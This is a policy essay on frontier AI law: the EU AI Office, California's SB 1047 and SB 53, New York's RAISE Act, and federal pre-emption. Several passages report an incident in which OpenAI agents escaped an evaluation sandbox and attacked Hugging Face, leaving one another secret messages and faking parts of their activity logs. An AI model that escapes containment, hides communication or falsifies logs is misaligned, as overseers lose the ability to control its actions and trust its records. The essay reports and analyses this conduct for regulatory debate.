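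Defenders of broad wording reply that a precise list would have gone out of date within months. Nobody drafting the Act in 2023 would have thought to mention agents using a stranger's website as a chat room. That is a fair reason to keep the statute general and put the specifics in the Code, which is easier to revise. The Code could require signatories to report any unauthorised access to an outside system, harmful or not. California and New York have since passed reporting duties, so developers will have to decide which incidents to report to more than one regulator anyway.

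Staffing is the most serious weakness. Stan reported that the unit that exercises the new powers had 36 people in July. That is roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Pisonero Hernández, writing for Agence Europe, put the number working on AI safety at 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

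The Commission points out that it can call on the Scientific Panel, has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, and is recruiting. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, so employees like the two who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring can now go to a regulator in confidence. But outside advisers and tips cannot replace engineers who can test a model. The EU plans to expand its capacity for evaluations, especially in cybersecurity, but Virkkunen acknowledged in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that it only aims to have this working by 2027.

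Until then, the AI Office will depend heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others asked EU leaders to build the means to verify companies' compute figures and test results. The AI Office already has the legal right to verify both.

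## California and New York: a vetoed bill and two disclosure laws

California's law on frontier AI requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain accidents. It doesn't let officials test a model, as the EU's AI Office can, or take one off the market. In August 2024 the state's legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release an unreasonably dangerous model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but its governor signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to replace much of it with text from California's enacted law.

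### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, known as SB 1047, in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. If another company spent more than $10 million training such a model further, that company became responsible for the new version.

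The developer's duties began well before release:

1. **Before training**, it had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".
2. **Before release**, it had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and take reasonable care to prevent one. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model.
3. **Afterwards**, it had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year.

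Critical harms included mass casualties from biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Courts already apply the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases. They compare what a company did with what a sensible company would have done, given how likely and how bad the harm was and what precautions would have cost.

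The bill would have let the attorney general sue to stop a violation and to recover damages. A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. A first penalty could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest covered model.

Wiener had softened the bill to get it this far. Early drafts required "reasonable assurance" against critical harms and made developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March 2024 version, which would also have set up a new state entity to oversee frontier models. By August, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill had dropped the perjury clause and replaced the new entity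 with a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the changes, then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies. Senator Scott Wiener argued that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that their voluntary promises were, as he put it after the veto, "not enforceable".

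OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules, although Congress showed no sign of doing so. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered California's position as the centre of the industry. Eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Newsom and called the concerns behind the bill "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

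### The dispute over open weights

The opponents' best arguments concerned open-weight models. A developer required to be able to shut down every copy of its model could never publish the weights. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li of Stanford argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone might have to delete it. Wiener had amended the bill to address this. The final version required companies to be able to turn off only the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The amendment made it possible for developers of open-weight models to comply, but it also made the shutdown duty least effective for those models, which are the hardest to recall.

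Responsibility for altered models was a harder problem. The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models would not cause critical harm, unless the company modifying the model had spent more than $10 million on the changes. Removing a model's safety training costs far less than that, so the developer of an open model would have had to judge whether it would be safe to publish without any safeguards. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep-learning team, compared a model to an electric motor, which a buyer can put in a blender or a bomb. On this view, the law should punish people who use a model to cause harm.

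Supporters replied that the bill would affect few open models, if any. Meta's largest at the time, Llama 3.1 405B, was trained with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well under half the bill's threshold. The bill also excluded harms from publicly available information, so a developer would not have been liable for harm that resulted from its model repeating a textbook. A university or start-up that adapted Llama for a few thousand dollars would have had no obligations under the bill.

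But Meta's next model could easily have exceeded the bill's threshold, and university researchers depended on large companies continuing to release their models for free. A lawyer advising Meta would have seen a vague standard, penalties in the tens of millions of dollars and no commercial need to publish the weights. The lawyer's safest advice would have been to keep them private, whether or not a court would have found their release unreasonable.

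The bill would therefore have made it riskier to publish the weights of a very capable model, and its supporters mostly wanted that, because publication is irreversible. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether models anywhere near that dangerous were coming soon. Later events have supported both sides. Models have since become good enough at hacking to break into other companies' systems. But the leading open-weight models now come from China, and some, such as Kimi K2.5, were trained with less than a tenth of the compute in the bill's threshold. SB 1047 would not have covered them and would have restrained mainly Meta. Wiener now says that "the genie is out of the bottle" on open models.

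### Newsom's reasons

Both chambers passed the bill by large majorities, 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law that left it out could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and would have applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) also pointed to other bills on his desk that dealt with present dangers, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

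Newsom's objection to regulating models by size is stronger now that some capable models need so little compute. But it was an odd reason to veto the bill, because a gap in a law's coverage is normally a reason to extend it, and a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. His complaint about basic functions also overstated the burden. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarises most of the bill's requirements as having a safety policy, telling the state what it is and following it. The ban on unreasonable risk went further, and the industry disliked it most.

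### From an expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that experts would help the state find a better approach. Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, with "trust but verify" as its motto. The report argued that developers know far more about their models than any official does, so the state should make them disclose what they know, protect employees who contradict them, collect reports of accidents and encourage outside checks.

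Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature, which covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he expanded it to follow the experts' recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
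|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million to train | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Those with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Written safety plan | Yes, published with redactions | Yes, published with redactions |
| Standard of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None beyond following the company's own plan |
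| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Independent audit | Every year | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

In the plan, which SB 53 calls a frontier AI framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and addresses catastrophic risks and how it protects its model weights. All frontier developers, including those below the revenue threshold, must publish a report on each new frontier model and notify the state of critical incidents.

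The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Anthropic has since used the same casualty and damage thresholds in its own proposals.

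The number is a reasonable way to tell companies which dangers to plan for. It works much less well for deciding which accidents they must report, because a regulator can learn a lot from near misses. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

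Some of these limits came from late amendments, which the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis lists. The amendments restricted certain incident categories to incidents causing harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also took companies' assessments of risks from internal use out of the public disclosures. The state's Office of Emergency Services now receives summaries of these assessments in confidence. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to industry lobbying. OpenAI had lobbied against the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

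The whistleblower section bars developers from punishing covered employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who ran training jobs and noticed that nobody was monitoring them might not qualify. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) attributes this narrow coverage, too, to late amendments.

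A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough for the full set of duties to apply. The EU can fine the same company €15 million or more. Bad publicity would probably cost a developer more than the $1 million penalty.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Alex Bores, a Democrat and former software engineer, sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly. The bill covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It required them to have safeguards and cybersecurity, and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation prefers this approach to California's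 because it gives the state some recourse against a company that publishes a poor plan and follows it.

New York governors often sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul used that leverage, reportedly threatening to veto the bill unless legislators agreed to replace its entire text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed it in December 2025 with a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That was a fair criticism of a phrase like "unreasonable risk". An agency could have made the phrase more specific, but the compromise dropped the ban instead.

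The amendment also replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state Senate passed it 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026), and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

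Bores did save some provisions that California lacks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and lets the office write rules. This rulemaking power may matter more than the penalties. If a new kind of accident falls outside the reporting duty, New York's office may be able to clarify the duty by rule, whereas California has had to wait for its legislature. Illinois has enacted a third law built on safety frameworks and incident reports, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

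### The first alleged breach

The large developers published frameworks for SB 53 around the time it took effect. Several already had voluntary frameworks, so the main change was that a developer could now violate the law by failing to keep commitments it had published.

Within six weeks a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of doing so. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new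 AI safety law*, OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test of such independence.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, would not say whether he was investigating, and no penalty has become public. The case exposed a weakness in making companies' own plans binding, because a vague promise is harder to enforce than a precise one if the developer can argue about what it meant. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law requires so little, letting a company choose its plan and change it as needed.

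### An attack that nobody had to report

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's frontier AI law. Nobody had died, and KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

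The second point is open to dispute. The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking. Outside investigators found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Bonta could argue that the agents deceived the developer during a test of something else. He would still have to show that this revealed a materially greater risk of a disaster on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the state's own emergency officials have taken the opposite view.

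Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He is probably right about the reporting duty. Developers would have had to report a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of their controls, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill's ban on unreasonable risk would not have applied, because the ban exempted training and reasonable evaluation. This assumes the models exceeded the bill's compute and cost thresholds.

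The audits might have made a bigger difference than the ban. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, but OpenAI set the terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or its response. An auditor with a legal duty would have had reason to ask about both. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna still thinks regulation belongs at the federal level.

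Bonta opened an investigation into the attack in September. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, he cited state laws on consumer protection, data security and privacy, among others. He can also use the agreement he signed when he cleared OpenAI's restructuring. In February he told Reuters (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026) that he was building an AI accountability programme while investigating xAI over sexualised images. His public actions against AI companies have relied mostly on powers he had before SB 53.

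### Has disclosure changed a decision?

No public evidence shows that a developer delayed, altered or cancelled a release because of SB 53. OpenAI sold GPT-5.3-Codex despite the complaint, and the company had no legal duty to tell the state about its largest known accident. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

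The best candidate for a case where SB 53 changed a company's behavior is OpenAI's pause on some internal work with its Astra model in August, after the model reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's framework calls for stronger security at that level, and SB 53 makes the framework enforceable, which gave OpenAI's lawyers one more reason to insist on following it. But OpenAI would probably have paused anyway, because it had made that promise before the law existed and its models had attacked another company only weeks earlier.

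The Future of Life Institute's latest safety index, which KQED cites, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger levels. A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises could encourage them to weaken those promises, although competition explains the changes at least as well. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the developer publishes the new framework and its reasons for the change.

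*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, since legislators who act too early may entrench bad rules. Wiener still calls the law strong and says the work is unfinished. The frameworks did give the Midas Project something specific to check, whereas the White House's framework is secret. But the evidence that changed minds in Sacramento in 2026 came from journalists, outside researchers and an OpenAI blog post. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public records requests, so the state may know more than it has disclosed. The state's first anonymised summary of the reports is due in January 2027.

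### California reconsiders

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stricter cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI software company, warned that the cost could create a "moat" around established developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made much the same argument on behalf of small companies a year earlier. The revenue test mostly addresses this concern for now, since a start-up with sales below $500 million would be exempt from any duties that apply only to large developers.

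In September, Newsom signed an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported. He had also signed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the recommendations that resulted from the order on 18 November. They would have the state set minimum standards, require outside testing throughout development and let officials order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders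 Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

On 7 December, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to rewrite SB 53. Her page, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), lists Encode AI, one of the groups behind SB 53, as a co-sponsor. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the bill as placing outside evaluators inside the companies, adding emergency shutdown powers and lowering the compute threshold to the EU's 10<sup>25</sup>. A second bill, SB 27, would go much further, limiting the share of computing power that developers may use for AI research and possibly how fast models improve. Bonta's department is co-sponsoring both bills.

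AB 1 would revive the independent checks and shutdown provisions of SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and it is stricter in some respects. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their own models, while AB 1 would let the state order a shutdown. Congress could still override such a law. A draft federal bill described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) would suspend state rules on model development for three years.

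## Washington against the states: who may legislate

Congress can override any state's AI law, but only by passing a law of its own. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. President Trump then told his administration to challenge state laws in court and to withhold money from states that kept them. By late November 2026 that campaign had produced no ruling against a state AI law, although Colorado had rewritten its law while a lawsuit was pending.

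### Floors and ceilings

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. Under the US constitution's supremacy clause, valid federal law prevails when the two conflict. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws the statute displaces. If it doesn't, a court can still find that the laws conflict, for example because a company cannot obey both at once.

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which does not. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious accident. If Congress gave them 15 days, New York could keep its deadline under a floor, but under a ceiling developers there would have 15 days. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, cites the Clean Air Act as a model of a federal floor. It also distinguishes pre-emption, which replaces state rules with a federal one, from a moratorium, which stops states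 from regulating for a time and need not put a federal rule in place.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a moratorium that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that restricted AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The last category includes ordinary software that screens job applicants or sets rents, so the moratorium would have covered far more than frontier developers. It offered no federal protections to replace the state laws.

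Supporters of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws put it in a budget bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and in 2025 that meant winning over seven Democrats, as LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* points out.

Forty state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers opposed the moratorium, according to a later letter from members of Congress (Matsui, 2025). Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas, both Republicans, negotiated a five-year version. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest federation of American unions, told senators that the new version was "dangerously worse" than the original. Blackburn then abandoned the compromise, and on 1 July the Senate voted to remove the moratorium from the bill.

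The 99 to 1 vote overstates how much senators disliked the idea. Once the compromise had collapsed, supporters had little to gain from defending a clause that was certain to lose, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Supporters tried again that autumn to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the text they released on 7 December.

### What the president ordered

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 four days later. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave officials five main tasks:

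- The attorney general had to set up a task force within 30 days, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws and make those states ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- Other departments had to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that had no such laws or agreed not to enforce them.
- Two federal commissions had to look for ways to override state laws with their existing powers. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for models. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when a state law that makes a developer alter a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceiving consumers.
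- Two White House advisers had to draft a bill for Congress. It could not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centres, or a state's own purchase and use of AI.

None of this repeals a state law, which stays in force until the state repeals it, a court blocks it or Congress displaces it. The supremacy clause gives priority to the constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not to a president's instructions. The president can send government lawyers to court, but they need a legal argument that would also work without the order. He can attach conditions to grants only where Congress has left him discretion to do so, which is why the order limits the broadband penalty to what federal law allows. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws,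 according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

An order can still put pressure on a state. A governor who expects to lose federal money, or to spend years in court against the Justice Department, may decide that a law isn't worth the trouble.

The White House sent Congress its recommendation on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called the proposal "light on protection". Congress did not enact it.

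The FTC's statement was due by 11 March, but the commissioners did not seek comments on a draft until 1 July. Under the draft, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. This is a weak basis for overriding a state law, because the federal ban on deceptive practices does not mention AI, and a policy statement does not bind judges, who decide for themselves what a statute means.

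### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" when they made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring. Trump singled out the law in his order, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results between groups. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026.

xAI sued in April, and on 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case. It was the first time the federal government had sought to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. The department relied mainly on the constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It argued that the law made companies prevent unintended differences in outcomes by race and sex, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. There was no federal AI statute for it to rely on.

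Three days later, a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that companies would be safe from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request to block the law. The judge had not decided whether the law was constitutional.

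Colorado's legislature then replaced the law by large majorities, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law requires transparency and documentation, and gives consumers rights, when automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that the change may make some or all of the lawsuit's claims moot.

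The administration can count this as a success, though how much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. Colorado's legislature had already postponed the law once, and Polis had supported the ten-year moratorium in 2025. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat the governor already wanted.

Minnesota has kept its ban on "nudification" technology, which alters a picture of a real person to show realistic intimate parts that were not in the original. The law sets penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and the Justice Department filed in support (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*).

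The ruling leaves the free-speech question open, and xAI has appealed. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains that the judge relied mainly on the lack of irreparable harm and on xAI's delay in suing, which was about three months after the law passed.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that offered something to both the states' critics and the safety groups. *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment: setting the goals of training, training the model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

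States would have kept their general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, and any rules about how companies offer or use AI after deployment. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law requiring summaries of training data and part of another on watermarks, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The office described the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and pre-empting it.

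In exchange, the largest developers would have had federal duties for the first time. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the main ones:

- Developers would publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations.
- They would report critical incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.
- They would hire auditors licensed by CAISI, which would get $100 million a year for three years.
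- Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a breach of federal AI law could recover twice their lost pay.
- Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff.

State attorneys general could also have sued to enforce the audit rules, but a federal suit over the same violations would have put theirs on hold.

This was a better offer than the moratorium, and it improved on the state laws in one respect. It counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a "critical safety incident", whether or not anyone was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, which California officials decided fell outside their law. The audit requirement looked less durable, because it expired after three years. The first audit was due within a year and another every six months after that, so each developer might have faced only five. Auditors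 would also have been immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had approved, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

The draft would have restricted the states more than the word "development" might suggest, barring them from regulating anything that happens before a model's release, including internal tests like the ones that led to the Hugging Face attack. It would also have forbidden the monitoring rule that OpenAI asked California for in August.

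### Why the draft failed to win support

The three Democrats who lead their party's House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy refused to back the draft on the day it appeared. The commission's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) said the draft did not meet "the enormity of the moment". One of the three, Ted Lieu of California, said it left out many issues and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026).

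The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union answered "Hard no" to the bill and called it a giveaway to the industry (AFT, *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*). Civil rights groups objected that it did nothing about discrimination by AI systems (Route Fifty, *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*, 2026). More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter saying the draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers" during rapid technological change (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

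More than 130 groups made the most detailed objection in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), arguing that development and deployment cannot be separated. If a state forbids a company from offering a chatbot that explains how to build a bioweapon, the company has to train the model to refuse. The company's lawyers could then claim that the state was regulating development.

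States have a decent answer in the draft's wording, which barred only laws "specifically" about development and expressly protected laws about what companies offer to the public, even if obeying them meant retraining a model. But some laws would have been hard to classify. A state law against releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, like the bill Newsom vetoed, regulates both distribution, which the draft left to the states, and the decision that a model is safe to release, which the draft counted as development.

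The groups added that companies would not have to win such cases, because the cost of litigation could make a state give up. Colorado provides some evidence for this, since its attorney general agreed to suspend a law that no court had found unlawful.

The draft also had opponents on the right. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called pre-emption a "non-starter", and the industry group NetChoice said the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict duties on companies. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the audits but not the bar on state laws. The sponsors had combined these two proposals, but many supporters of each opposed the other.

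### How much the state laws conflict

Companies often complain of a "patchwork" of state laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three state laws on frontier models with the federal draft:

| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Same | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
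| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation, per day |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, by licensed auditors |
| Filing of ownership details with the state | No | Yes | Yes | No |

A developer can obey all three state laws by following the strictest rule in each row. It would report every incident within 72 hours, hire an auditor and file some extra forms. The laws duplicate some work but don't contradict each other, and the expense is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. Demand Progress and its allies are right that legislators deliberately kept these laws alike.

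The laws on how companies use AI vary more. Colorado requires notices about automated decisions, Texas bans certain intentional misuses, and several states regulate self-driving cars. A small firm selling hiring software across the country has a much stronger case than OpenAI for complaining about a patchwork of state laws. But the June draft would have left most of these laws in place and imposed uniformity where state laws already agreed. It would have done little for the start-ups that Trump's order mentioned.

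The frontier laws may not continue to agree. California's SB 27, for example, would limit the computing power that developers can use for AI research. Training one model for California and another for everyone else would be very expensive, so a California limit could in practice bind the whole country.

### One rule or fifty

That possibility is the best argument for a national rule. Voters in Ohio have no say in who governs California, yet California's decisions would affect them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the sponsors of the June draft gave uniformity as one of their main reasons for it.

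Trump's order turned a similar point into a legal claim that some state laws reach beyond state borders and interfere with interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that favour local businesses over outsiders, but the frontier AI laws treat a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco. And in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork that effectively governs how farmers in other states raise their pigs. Interstate commerce is therefore a better reason for Congress to legislate than for a judge to strike down the AI laws.

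Supporters of pre-emption also cite competition with China. Josh Vlasto, who co-founded a political committee backed by the AI industry, said state rules would "slow us in the race against China", according to BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown*. The effect would depend on the rule. A cap on computing power for research might well slow American developers, but a duty to publish a safety plan hardly could. Chinese companies also face regulation, since they must satisfy officials before they launch a chatbot.

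The argument for the states rests mainly on Congress's record. The AFL-CIO called the states the "last line of defense" in another letter of June 2025, and since then three states have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has passed none. States can also learn from one another, as New York and Illinois did when they built on California's law. Colorado could abandon a law it regretted without changing the rules elsewhere.

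Supporters of state AI laws sometimes claim more public backing than they can show. Matsui and colleagues cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules on AI safety and data security. The survey is strong evidence that most adults want rules, but it doesn't show whether they would prefer Congress or their state legislature to write them.

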